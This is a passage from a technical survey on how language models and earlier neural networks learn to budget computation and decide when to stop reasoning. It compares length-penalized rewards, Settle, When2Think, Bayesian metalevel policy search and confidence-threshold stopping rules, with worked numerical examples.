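The clearest example is *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, in which De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths put a version of the value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with known answer y, the reward for a reasoning trace z is

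reward(z) = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ log(length of z).

P(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the known answer after writing the trace, and P(y | x) is the probability without the trace. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the reasoning helped. The last term penalizes computation, with length measured in tokens and γ set to 0.1.

Suppose the model would give the right answer half the time without reasoning. It writes three traces of 20, 60 and 200 tokens, which raise that probability to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. Their rewards are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11, so the middle trace has the highest reward. The longest trace raises the probability most, but its extra gain over the middle trace is smaller than the extra penalty for its length.

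This penalty depends on the logarithm of length, so every doubling subtracts the same 0.07, whether the trace grows from 10 tokens to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. De Sabbata and colleagues also tried a linear penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per token, and found it adequate, but the logarithmic one worked better for traces of very different lengths.

They used the reward in a procedure called expert iteration. In each round, the current model wrote four traces for each question in a set drawn from school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. When a trace led to a wrong answer, the model tried again with the right answer as a hint. A program scored the traces that reached the right answer and kept the best one for each question. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model to reproduce the kept traces. That copy wrote the traces for the next round, which added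 512 questions to the set.

The resulting model has never received a reward as input or learned to predict one. It was trained to imitate text that scored well. It couldn't calculate the reward at run time, because the formula requires the right answer. The term for answering without a trace is the same for all four traces on a question, so it doesn't affect which ones are selected. Selection therefore favors traces that lead to the right answer in few tokens, and the model learns to write such traces.

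De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with STaR, a similar procedure that keeps correct traces regardless of length. Across three models, their method matched STaR's accuracy with 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens. They also divided the test questions into easy ones, which the model Phi-2 could answer without reasoning, and hard ones, which it couldn't. The table gives the average length of the traces in tokens.

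| Model | STaR: hard, easy | Length-sensitive reward: hard, easy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 135, 91 | 122, 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 126, 64 | 99.5, 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 149, 98 | 125, 32 |

Most of the saving came from easy questions. This pattern was partly present from the start, because the researchers began with example traces that were longer for questions that seemed harder. Their training widened the gap in trace length between hard and easy questions, while STaR's narrowed it.

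The habit also carried over to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions outside the training data. Phi-2 wrote 37 percent fewer tokens in macroeconomics and 35 percent fewer in US history, where written reasoning seemed to lower accuracy, but only 20 percent fewer in chemistry and 12 percent fewer in mathematics, where reasoning helped. The researchers picked these four subjects out of 57 to illustrate the pattern, so the results are weak evidence for it. Even if the pattern holds generally, a model could produce it with a crude rule, such as writing more when the question contains numbers.

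### Earlier networks that learned to halt

Training a network to choose its own amount of computation is an older idea than reasoning models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied it to networks that read a sequence one item at a time, letting them process each item for several rounds before moving to the next. *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computational Time* (2018) explains that a small halting unit produces a probability after each round, and the network moves on once their sum reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and outputs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it would stop after the third round.

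In the closely related version in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017), the halting probability is σ(Wu + b), where u is the network's current state, W and b are learned numbers, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. This is about as simple as a learned mapping from state to decision can be. Training penalizes each round, but the penalty doesn't appear in the formula, and the halting unit doesn't have to represent the benefit of another round either.

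Graves reported large improvements on four artificial tasks, including adding integers and sorting numbers, and the network adapted its number of steps to each problem. On text from Wikipedia, the network spent more computation where the next character was harder to predict, such as after the end of a word, but its predictions did not improve much. Apparently, it had learned to respond to difficulty, which was a poor guide to the value of computation in this setting. In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) also worked on teaching a network how long to compute.

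In *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017) gave a network more to decide. Its task was to fire a spaceship's thrusters once so that the ship would reach a target 11 time steps later, despite the gravity of up to five planets. A controller proposed a firing, and a manager either carried it out or sent it to an "expert", a model that predicted where the ship would go. The controller could then use the prediction to propose something better, up to ten times. Each consultation added a fixed penalty to the final error, and the manager was trained to minimise the total.

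The manager learned by REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely when good results follow them. REINFORCE is model-free, so the manager doesn't have to predict the consequences of its choices. The manager takes in the situation and the history of proposals and outputs a probability for each option. The paper's appendix describes the manager as choosing in proportion to immediate and expected future reward, but this is the ideal that training approximates. Neither the design nor the training method requires these probabilities to be forecasts of reward. The experts predict the ship's path, not the benefit of consulting them again.

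When the manager had a single expert, it consulted the expert more often on harder cases. Compared with the best fixed number of consultations, its total cost was typically 11 percent lower when the expert was a learned simulator and 15 percent lower when the expert was an exact one. The results were weaker when the manager also had to choose between an accurate expert and a crude one. It mostly picked the accurate one, but only 9 percent of the trained versions beat the best fixed number of consultations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this partly to a training term that kept the manager's choices somewhat random. Proponents of the explicit view claim an advantage in choosing among several computations, so the result gives the amortized view little support on that point.

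### Settle: learning to stop when the answer has stopped changing

De Sabbata's reward contains something like a value of computation, but Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) show in *Settle* that training can work without one. Their method teaches a reasoning model to stop when its answer has settled, using labels that come entirely from the model's own answers.

To make the labels, they cut each recorded trace at up to 40 points, mostly at paragraph breaks and before phrases such as "Wait". At each point they stopped the reasoning and had the model give a short answer. A point is labeled "stop" if its answer and every later one agree with the answer at the end of the trace, and "continue" otherwise. In one trace about a pie chart, the model first reached the right answer of 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, then switched to 106 and later returned to 107. Its answer was stable only from 1,573 tokens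 onward, so the stop labels begin there.

Reasoning models mark the end of their reasoning with a special token. Brown and colleagues trained the model to raise the probability of that token at points labelled "stop" and lower it at points labelled "continue". If y is 1 for a stop label and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of the closing token, the loss at each labelled point is

−[w·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)].

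A separate penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to those of the original. Without it, the model almost never produced an answer.

The weight w decides how eager the model is to stop. Suppose that at some point in a trace the answer is stable with probability q. The closing probability that minimises the expected loss is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w at 0.10, the main setting, the closing probability is 0.09 for an answer that is 50 percent likely to be stable, 0.47 for one that is 90 percent likely, and 0.91 for one that is 99 percent likely. Raising w to 0.25 increases the closing probability for the 90 percent case to 0.69. So w acts partly like a penalty on computation, but only during training, since the finished model doesn't take w as an input.

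The labels are a rough cue to the value of computation. If the answer will never change, further reasoning gains nothing, so stopping is correct however little computation it would save. If the answer will change, the label is "continue", even if the change is from right to wrong or takes another 5,000 tokens. Brown and colleagues make the labels without using the correct answers, and some "stop" labels fall on consistently wrong answers. Those labels are sensible, because reasoning that never corrects a wrong answer is also wasted.

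At run time the model generates text until it produces the closing token. On MATH-500, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 40 percent fewer tokens after training, 2,904 instead of 4,829, and its accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 percent. Training the model to imitate the same traces, each cut at its first stable answer, gave 87.5 percent accuracy at an average of about 2,350 tokens, compared with 93.6 percent for Settle with the higher weight at the same average length. Imitation teaches one stopping point and the exact words before it, whereas Settle's labels cover many acceptable stopping points in each trace.

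Settle has no clear lead over DEER, a method that pauses to check the model's confidence in a trial answer. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, Settle scored 94.4 percent using 2,904 tokens, and DEER, tuned to a similar length, scored 94.0 percent using 2,795. But Settle needs no trial answers at run time, which made it about 1.7 times as fast when the computer handled 32 questions at once.

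The timings give a rough estimate of how many questions the model must answer before training saves more time than it took. A training run took 56 minutes on one processor, and gathering the trial answers for the labels took another 32. When the model answered one question at a time, training saved 8.3 seconds per question, so it would make up those 88 minutes after about 630 questions. With 32 questions at once, the saving shrank to 0.2 seconds each, and the break-even point would be about 24,000 questions. A widely used model would reach either number quickly, even after adding the time to collect traces and tune the settings.

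Brown and colleagues also tested what the closing token's probability represented after training. They compared pairs of points equally far into different traces, where only one point had a right answer that would stay right. The trained model gave the closing token a higher probability at that point in 81 percent of pairs, compared with 51 percent for the untrained model, which is about chance. When both current answers were right, the trained model still gave the token a higher probability after the answer that would last in 70 percent of pairs. So the model had learned to forecast whether an answer will last, and it uses that forecast to decide when to stop. It isn't only reacting to difficulty or to the time already spent. But the forecast isn't an estimate of value, because neither the labels nor the model's inputs include the size of the possible gain or the price of the tokens needed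 to get it.

### When2Think: smaller bonuses for long reasoning on easy questions

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, train a model to decide both whether to reason and how long to continue. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A reference model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the researchers stored its success rate and average number of tokens. These two numbers determine the reward:

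reward = c × (1 + 0.05b) − a.

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate. The size of the bonus depends on b, which is 1 if the model answers without reasoning. If the model reasons for n tokens on a problem where the reference average is m, then b = exp(−an/m), which shrinks as the trace gets longer, and does so faster on easy problems.

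If the reference model always solves a problem, a is 0.9, and a right answer earns a bonus of 0.020 after reasoning of average length, compared with 0.050 without reasoning. Reasoning then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by a relative 3 percent or so, for example from 0.900 to 0.927. On a problem that the reference model solves twice in 16 attempts, the bonus after reasoning is 0.045, so a relative increase of half a percent is enough. The reward thus trades off accuracy against computation, and it penalizes computation less on hard problems.

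When2Think starts half of its training attempts with reasoning and half without, so that the model learns from both. It scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of other attempts in the same batch. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. When2Think has no critic, so no network has to estimate a value even during training. When the trained model receives a question, it either closes its reasoning section at once or starts filling it.

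Problems in MATH-500 range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. The model chose to reason on a steadily larger share of problems as the level rose, from about 0.2 to over 0.7. At level 1, it used 619 tokens on average, down from 1,199 for the model it started from, and its accuracy rose from 92.1 to 95.8 percent. At level 5, it used 4,554 tokens, down from 6,830, and its accuracy hardly changed.

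On AIME 2024, the model used 28 percent fewer tokens, and its chance of getting at least one of three attempts right rose from 46 to 56 percent. The choice between reasoning and answering directly can't explain these changes, because the model reasoned on every problem. Extra math training probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. DeepScaleR-Preview, a standard reasoning model trained on the same data, reached 58 percent with even fewer tokens.

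### Unfamiliar problems and new prices

A learned stopping rule reflects the cases it was trained on. In competition mathematics, more thought usually helps with a problem that looks hard. A question about an obscure date may look just as hard, but if the model doesn't know the date, no amount of reasoning will produce it. A rule trained on mathematics problems may waste tokens on such a question.

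When2Think shows signs of this. Shim and colleagues tested it on 1,300 questions from 13 subjects, including law, history and biology. The share of easy questions on which it reasoned fell by only 4 percentage points, and the share of other questions fell by less, so the habit of answering easy questions directly had barely carried over. Its accuracy rose at every level, but it saved more tokens on hard questions (16 percent) than on easy ones (8 percent). On MATH-500 it had saved more on easy problems, with 48 percent at level 1 and 33 percent at level 5.

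Settle's results on other benchmarks are uneven too. Brown and colleagues trained it on traces from 50 mathematics problems and kept the same weight throughout.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before and after training | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.1%, 94.5% | 43% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 66.6%, 70.4% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.6%, 55.9% | 13% |
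| AMC23 (competition problems) | 93.4%, 90.8% | 36% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics) | 48.2%, 44.5% | 49% |

The model saved the most tokens on Minerva, where it also lost the most accuracy. On a separate set of harder mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 80.5 percent. Retraining with w at 0.025 limited the loss to one point, but the model then saved only 8 percent of its tokens on AMC23. Harder problems required a different tendency to stop early, and the model could not adjust that tendency by itself.

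Defenders of the amortized view can reply that forecasts have the same weakness. Re-FORC and ZIP-RC also learned their forecasts from mathematics problems, and a system that relies on poor value estimates will budget its computation poorly. Broader training data should help both kinds of system, and De Sabbata's model kept most of its computational savings on subjects it hadn't trained on.

That reply doesn't cover changes in the penalty on computation. Forecasts like BELT's remain usable after such a change, but a rule trained under the old penalty still reflects it. De Sabbata's γ, Settle's w and the 0.05 in When2Think's reward all take effect during training, so changing any of them requires retraining, as with OS-Pruner. This hardly matters for a model that always runs under the same penalty. A model that offers users several levels of effort needs either a separate rule for each level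 or a single rule that takes the level as an input.

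## The intermediate view: a network can mix value estimates with learned rules

On the intermediate view, explicit and amortized metareasoning are the ends of a range, and a network can estimate some values while leaving the rest to learned rules. Cases that are hard to classify are therefore normal. One example is a stopping rule that takes the penalty for computation as an input. It learned its mapping from state to decision in training, as the amortized view describes, but its decision takes the current penalty into account on every problem.

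### Two steps that training can replace

Explicit metareasoning works out what the options are worth, then chooses among them. Training can replace either step with a learned function. A system may calculate the values from a model of the problem each time it runs, or predict them with a function it has learned. It may then take the option with the highest value, or pass the values to a learned rule that makes the decision.

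A learned rule applied to calculated values is the least familiar of the four combinations. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) describes motion-planning programs that work this way. They search for a short path and track the exact length of the best one found so far. A trained policy uses that length to decide whether to keep searching.

| | Choice by comparison | Choice by learned rule |
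|---|---|---|
| **Values calculated at run time** | The one-step rule that Callaway and colleagues tested, which calculates the gain from one more computation and compares it with the price | The motion planners that Budd and colleagues describe |
| **Values predicted by a learned function** | ZIP-RC, which predicts reward and length and takes the action with the highest utility | BELT, which predicts whether answers are right and feeds the predictions to a fitted stopping rule |

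The motion planners calculate the value of stopping but not of continuing, so the learned rule has to make up for the missing value. Other systems divide the decision to stop between components. Brown and colleagues describe *ESTAR* (2026), in which a language model learns to propose stopping by writing a special token, and a separate classifier accepts or rejects each proposal.

### A value difference without separate values

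A network may also contain information about value without storing a value for any single option. Reinforcement learning often includes an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping choices random, so that the network keeps trying alternatives. The temperature parameter, τ, sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose that continuing is worth C, stopping is worth A, and the network continues with probability p. Training then maximizes

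pC + (1 − p)A + τH(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the choice. It is zero when the network always does the same thing and largest when p is one-half. The slope of the whole expression with respect to p is

C − A − τ log(p / (1 − p)).

At the best p this slope is zero, which gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = (C − A)/τ, or equivalently p = σ((C − A)/τ).

The left side of the first equation is the log-odds of continuing, which after ideal training equals the difference in value divided by the temperature. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the general version for any number of options and long sequences of choices.

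In the earlier example with two blocks of reasoning, continuing after a successful first block was worth 0.90 and answering was worth 0.70. With τ at 0.05, the log-odds of continuing are 0.20/0.05 = 4, so the network continues 98 percent of the time. After a failed block, continuing was worth 0.47 and answering 0.50, which gives log-odds of −0.6 and a 35 percent chance of continuing. Anyone who knows τ can multiply the log-odds by it to recover the differences in value, 0.20 and −0.03.

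Before the first block, answering was worth 0.60 and continuing was worth 0.65, or 0.661 with the bonus for randomness that the network will earn at its next decision. The bonus raises the log-odds of continuing from 1 to 1.2, so the network continues 77 percent of the time. These log-odds measure value under the reward used in training, which includes the bonus.

The log-odds reflect the difference between the two options' values, which is enough to decide whether to stop. They leave out the overall level of the values, so they are the same whether the options are worth 0.65 and 0.60 or 0.25 and 0.20.

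Schulman and colleagues also showed that training a network to estimate values can change it in the same way as training it to act. Q-learning trains a network to predict the return from each option, while policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, adjust its choices directly. With the entropy term included, the gradient of Q-learning's prediction error splits into a policy gradient and a term that improves an estimate of the current state's overall value. They used this result to build a Q-learning method that closely matched how A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, learned in practice. So knowing which of the two methods trained a network may not be enough to tell whether it estimates values.

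Training for language models often penalizes moving away from the starting model instead of rewarding randomness. The log-odds of continuing then equal the starting model's log-odds plus (C − A)/τ. Suppose the starting model continues 99 percent of the time (log-odds of 4.6), and stopping is worth 0.10 more than continuing. With τ at 0.05, ideal training subtracts 2 from the log-odds, and the model still continues 93 percent of the time even though stopping is better. Only a comparison with the starting model's log-odds shows that stopping is worth more.

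### When only the sign is informative

Without the bonus or the penalty, the network maximizes pC + (1 − p)A. The best p is 1 if C is larger and 0 if A is larger, however small the difference. Training pushes the log-odds towards plus or minus infinity, and how far they move depends on how long training lasts.

If z is the log-odds, the slope of the payoff with respect to z is p(1 − p)(C − A). When training follows this slope from even odds, z depends only on the product of C − A and the training time. A difference of 0.05 therefore gives the same log-odds after 2,000 units of training as a difference of 0.20 after 500, about 4.5. The sign of z shows which option is better, but its size depends on both the value difference and the amount of training.

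Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, describe a model that completes the phrase "We had a" and earns a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Under a standard update, the log-odds of "wedding" grow without limit. They propose a modified update that settles at log-odds of 0.5, the difference in reward, so the model writes "wedding" about 62 percent of the time. When tested on a small network playing the prisoner's dilemma, the modified update kept the network's choices mixed, but it was unclear whether they were settling at the predicted probabilities.

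Reasoning models often move towards this extreme. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy often drops rapidly when models learn from automatically checked answers, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes this collapse as well documented. Even the sign can be wrong for a long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies policies that nearly always pick an inferior option. Standard training can take exponentially long to correct them, and may at first make the best option less likely.

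The probability of a single token can also mislead because the token that closes the reasoning can have a low probability at the end of a short, good trace. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found this in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, where they had a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 develop four candidate traces at once on 100 problems from MATH-500. When they kept the candidates with the highest average log-probability over the whole trace, the model got 92 percent right with responses of 2,609 tokens. When they kept those with the most probable latest token, it got 79 percent right with 2,129 tokens. Ordinary sampling gave 84 percent and 3,419 tokens. Much of the gap between the two searches came from the second one stopping too readily. Its accuracy rose to 89 percent, also at 2,609 tokens, when they required the closing token to rank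 higher before a trace could end.

The size of the log-odds may still be a useful cue. *ThinkBrake* (2025) ends the reasoning when the closing token's log-probability comes within a fixed margin of the most probable token's. How well this works depends on how closely the margin tracks the value of stopping, which in turn depends on the training. In Settle, for example, the log-odds of closing track how likely the answer is to stay the same, not the value of further reasoning.

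### Bayesian metalevel policy search

Bayesian metalevel policy search, an algorithm built by Callaway and colleagues, mixes calculation and learning within the value estimate itself. The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate, but upper and lower bounds are easier to find. Before subtracting the penalty for computing, the gain from further computation is at most the gain from perfect information. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, it is also at least the gain from one computation followed by a decision.

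The algorithm takes a weighted average of these two gains and a third, the gain from perfect information about only the matters that the computation concerns. For a computation c, it calculates

estimated value = w₁ × (gain from c alone) + w₂ × (gain from perfect information) + w₃ × (gain from perfect information about what c concerns) − w₄ × (price of c).

The first three weights add up to 1. The weight on the penalty for computing is at least 1, because one computation often leads to others that are also penalized. The algorithm stops when no computation has a positive estimated value.

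The two-option problem shows how such a formula can work. Only the second option's success rate is unknown, so the two perfect-information gains are equal and can share a weight. The table uses hand-picked weights of one-half on the gain from one simulation, one-half on the gain from perfect information, and 4 on the penalty for computation.

| Lead | Gain from one simulation | Gain from perfect information | Estimate at a price of 0.006 | Estimate at a price of 0.003 |
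|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.033 | −0.007 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.019 | −0.015 | −0.003 |

With these weights, the system stops at a lead of two when the penalty per simulation is 0.006 and at a lead of three when it is 0.003. These are the best stopping rules for the two penalties, and unlike the counter, the system doesn't have to be reset by hand when the penalty changes. Its estimates are rough. For example, at a lead of one with the higher penalty, it estimates the net value of continuing as 0.004, but the true value is 0.007.

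The real algorithm finds the weights by trial and error. It tries a set, measures the total reward those weights earn and uses the results so far to pick the next set. Because the search selects weights for the reward they earn, the estimates don't have to match the true values. Callaway and colleagues therefore checked separately whether they could. On the task of deciding when to stop gathering evidence, a weighted sum of the gains and the penalty for computing accounted for 91 to 100 percent of the variation in the exact value of computation.

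The best-fitting weights changed with the penalty for each computation. At a penalty of 0.001, they were 0.46 on the gain from one computation, 0.76 on the gain from perfect information and 4.5 on the penalty. At 0.1, they were 1, 0 and 1, which is the one-step rule. When the penalty is that high, there is little point in looking further ahead. A system with fixed weights responds to any change in the penalty, but after a large change it would need new weights to respond well.

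The mixture did best where looking ahead mattered. On planning problems with up to six successive moves, it earned an average of 0.392 per move, compared with 0.307 for the one-step rule. Choosing which simulation to run in the tornado example took one to three milliseconds, which is negligible when each simulation lasts between 15 minutes and 16 hours but would matter in a system whose individual computations took milliseconds. The time needed to calculate the exact gain from perfect information also grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the algorithm needs an exact model of how each computation will change its beliefs.

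### Learned performance profiles

Budd and colleagues avoid the need for such a model by learning from experience how a planner improves. They work with anytime planners, which can stop at any time and return their best plan so far. A performance profile describes how good that plan will be after a given amount of planning. Their profile also depends on the planner's internal state and the difficulty of the problem.

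In one test, a planner looks for a route to treasure on the sea floor, where deeper treasure tends to be worth more. The plan may barely improve for a while and then get much better when the planner finds a better treasure, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would often stop too early.

A deep Q-network controls the planner. At each of up to 20 checkpoints, it receives measures of the planner's progress, a short description of the problem and how heavily planning is penalized. It then either carries out the current plan or lets the planner continue, and it can also change a setting that makes the planner faster but less thorough. The network estimates the total remaining cost of each option and chooses the option with the lowest. Its estimate for carrying out the plan now is in effect a performance profile, because it predicts how good the current plan is. Its estimate for continuing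 includes everything that may follow, not only the next step.

The alternative was to measure the current plan's quality at every checkpoint by simulating it. This gave accurate values but increased the computation used for thinking by 50 to 100 percent. In these tests, a network trained with the simulated measurements learned to stop very early, and its total cost was higher than that of the network that predicted quality. Estimating quality from the planner's upper and lower bounds took almost no computation, but the estimates were too inaccurate and also led to a higher total cost than the learned predictions.

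The network also adapted to the penalty for planning time, which varied at random from 0 to 10 per checkpoint. At higher penalties it planned for less time and chose faster settings. In the treasure task, removing the description of the problem, which included the penalty, hurt performance more than removing the progress measures or the control over the planner's settings. In a second task, driving around a race track, removing the progress measures barely changed average performance, so the network could apparently budget its planning well there without them.

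These experiments don't show which mixture is best. Callaway and colleagues' deep Q-network did worse than the one-step rule, even after five million training steps. Budd and colleagues' network beat most of the alternatives they tried, but they didn't test it against Bayesian metalevel policy search or a one-step rule.

### What the range conceals

Defenders of the explicit view can reply that a difference in value is much less useful than separate estimates of its parts. Suppose that in one state 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer by 0.10, and in another 4,000 more would raise it by 0.25. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, continuing has a net value of 0.05 in both states, so an ideally trained network has the same log-odds of continuing in both. If the penalty doubles, the net values become 0 and −0.15. A system with separate forecasts of accuracy and length can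 calculate these new values, but they can't be recovered from the old log-odds, which are the same in both states. The log-odds are also not enough to decide whether to pass the question to another model, because that requires the level of the values as well as the difference. On this view, the range doesn't distinguish systems that can handle penalties and options absent from their training from systems that can't.

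The objection from the amortized side is that a value difference can be found in any language model's log-odds. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that the scores any language model gives to possible next tokens are the optimal values for some reward, under training with an entropy bonus. One can work backwards from the scores to that reward, though it may be a strange one. This holds even for the model that Brown and colleagues started from, whose closing-token probability was no better than chance at predicting whether a right answer would last. If such scores count as estimates of value, then every language model makes them, and the description doesn't explain how any particular model budgets its computation.

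This objection weakens two of the three grades of explicitness. Grade 1 requires only that value information be decodable, and it may be decodable from the log-odds of a network that learned only to act. Grade 3 requires separate scores for several options, which every language model produces for its possible next tokens, whether or not those scores are values.

Grade 2 still separates cases, because it requires an estimate that affects stopping as a value should, including when the penalty for computation changes. Bayesian metalevel policy search meets it, since its formula subtracts the penalty. Settle's model does not, because it cannot register a change in the penalty. Budd and colleagues' network is harder to classify. It planned less when the penalty for planning was higher, but after training on penalties from 0 to 10 it might have learned a suitable stopping point for each. Only the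 test for grade 2, which directly changes the network's internal estimate, could show whether the network uses a value estimate or these learned stopping points.

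## When a confidence threshold is enough and when it fails

A confidence threshold is about the simplest budgeting policy a network could learn. The network stops computing when its confidence in the current answer reaches a fixed level. This policy is optimal for some problems, even though it doesn't estimate the benefit of further computation.

### Where a fixed threshold is optimal

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the classic case in the 1940s. An observer must decide which of two hypotheses is true and can draw independent, equally informative pieces of evidence at a constant cost per piece. Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio reaches a fixed upper or lower limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure reaches the same accuracy with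 fewer observations on average.

*Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a financial adviser who watches an asset's price and must recommend buying or selling. Suppose that a rising asset goes up in 70 percent of observations and a falling one in 30 percent, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each upward move multiplies the odds of a rising asset by 7/3, and each downward move divides them by 7/3. The adviser therefore needs to remember only the lead, the number of upward moves minus the number of downward ones. At a lead of five, the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the adviser can be 98.6 percent sure that the asset is rising.

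The researchers calculated the policy that earns the most per unit of time. If the wait between a recommendation and the next asset takes as much time as 150 observations, the adviser should stop at a lead of five in either direction, however many observations that takes. If the wait takes only as much time as 50 observations, a mistake delays the adviser less, and the best stopping point drops to a lead of three, or 92.7 percent confidence.

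Confidence is enough here because it determines the probability of everything that could happen next. The next move is equally informative for an adviser who is 90 percent sure after a few observations and one who is 90 percent sure after many, so both have the same prospects. The continuation value therefore depends only on confidence. Someone can work out in advance the confidence at which continuing stops being worthwhile, and the adviser only has to check whether confidence has reached that level.

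The counter in the two-option problem worked for the same reason. Its lead of two corresponds to 80 percent confidence about which option is better. Halving the penalty per simulation raised the best lead to three, which corresponds to 89 percent. So even in the ideal case, a fixed threshold is optimal for only one penalty.

### Problems of mixed difficulty

The adviser's task changes if some assets are impossible to read. Suppose that half of them move up and down like a fair coin, so that watching them reveals nothing, and that the adviser can't tell in advance which ones these are. The same lead is then worth less the longer it took to build. Applying Bayes' rule to a lead of four gives these figures:

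| Observations so far | Chance that the recommendation is right |
|---|---|
| 4 | 81% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 40 | 54% |

Four upward moves in a row suggest an informative asset, but 22 upward moves and 18 downward ones, which give the same lead of four, are about what a fair coin would produce. Malhotra and colleagues found that the best policy for this mixture starts by requiring a lead of four and lowers the requirement to zero by the 44th observation. The confidence the adviser requires therefore falls from about 81 percent early on to 50 percent. They also proved that the required lead must fall to zero whenever some of the problems are insoluble, however small their share.

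The required confidence can fall while the required evidence rises or stays the same. In another mixture, half the assets move in their true direction 95 percent of the time and half only 60 percent. The best lead at which to stop rises from four to six as the easy assets drop out of contention, while the adviser's confidence on stopping falls from about 97 to 92 percent. When the two rates are 70 and 60 percent, the best lead stays at five for at least the first 50 observations, although a lead of five means 95 percent confidence early on and 90 percent later. In that case the lead is a better guide than confidence, because the adviser can use a fixed threshold for the lead but would need a falling one for confidence.

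Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, treat a more general problem, in which difficulty can take many values and the cost of each moment of observation may change over time. The best boundary on belief again depends on elapsed time, and Malhotra and colleagues report that it falls. The same boundary applies to easy and hard problems because the observer can infer difficulty only from the evidence and the time it has taken. A network could therefore handle mixed difficulty with a learned rule that uses only confidence and elapsed time.

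Sometimes the best choice is to give up on a problem. Malhotra and colleagues let the adviser skip an asset without making a recommendation and move on after a wait of 20 observations instead of 150. When half the problems are insoluble, the best policy skips an asset after watching it for a relatively long time and finding little evidence either way. If the wait after skipping is 40 observations, guessing is always better than skipping. If every asset is equally informative, skipping is pointless because the next one will take just as long to watch. A rule that stops only at high confidence keeps working on an insoluble problem until the budget runs out.

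### Two states with the same confidence

A clock helps when promising and hopeless problems look different after a while. They may also have the same confidence score at the moment of decision. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, compare the threshold rule with the Bellman equation for stopping. They prove that for any per-token penalty between 0 and 1, and any number K, there is a stopping problem in which the best policy gets more than K times the reward of the best fixed threshold. This holds even if the threshold rule uses the exact probability that the current answer is right.

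Their proof constructs such a problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each additional token subtracts 0.1, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. A model is in one of two equally likely states, and its current answer has a 0.05 chance of being right in both. In the promising state, one more token produces a right answer, for a net score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.90. In the hopeless state, continuing uses eight tokens and ends in a wrong answer, for a net score of −0.80.

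| Policy | Promising state | Hopeless state | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once in both | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Continue in both | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.05 |
| Continue only in the promising state | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

Since confidence is 0.05 in both states, any threshold leads to the same decision in both and earns at most 0.05. The best policy earns 9.5 times as much. If the current answer has a 0.005 chance of being right and the hopeless state uses nine tokens, the best policy earns 0.4525 and the best threshold earns 0.005, a factor of about 90. This factor can grow without limit because the threshold's payoff can approach zero, but the absolute difference stays below 0.5 in this construction.

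One more cue is enough to fix the rule. Suppose the promising state has a recognizable feature, such as an equation that lacks only its last line. A model that continues when it detects the feature and otherwise answers gets the full 0.475 without computing any values. This rule needs no adjustment when the penalty for further computation changes, as long as the penalty stays below 0.95. The theorem therefore refutes only rules that use confidence alone.

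Value estimation also needs such a feature. If nothing distinguished the two states, an accurate estimate of the value of continuing would be the same in both, and the best available policy would earn 0.05. So whenever a system that estimates values can beat a threshold on problems like this, its state contains information that a learned rule could also use, though training might not find it.

The size of the loss also depends on the model being unable to stop partway. If it could write one token, detect that no right answer had appeared and return to its old answer, it would lose only 0.1 in the hopeless state. Writing one token in every case would then earn 0.425 on average, most of what the best policy earns.

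### OS-Pruner against threshold rules

It is unclear whether real traces contain many pairs of states like these. To test how much a threshold on correctness loses in practice, Ehab and colleagues trained a stopping controller on the net payoff. They froze the reasoning model and added a trainable copy of its last two layers with a simple output unit. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, the unit turns the model's internal state into a probability of stopping.

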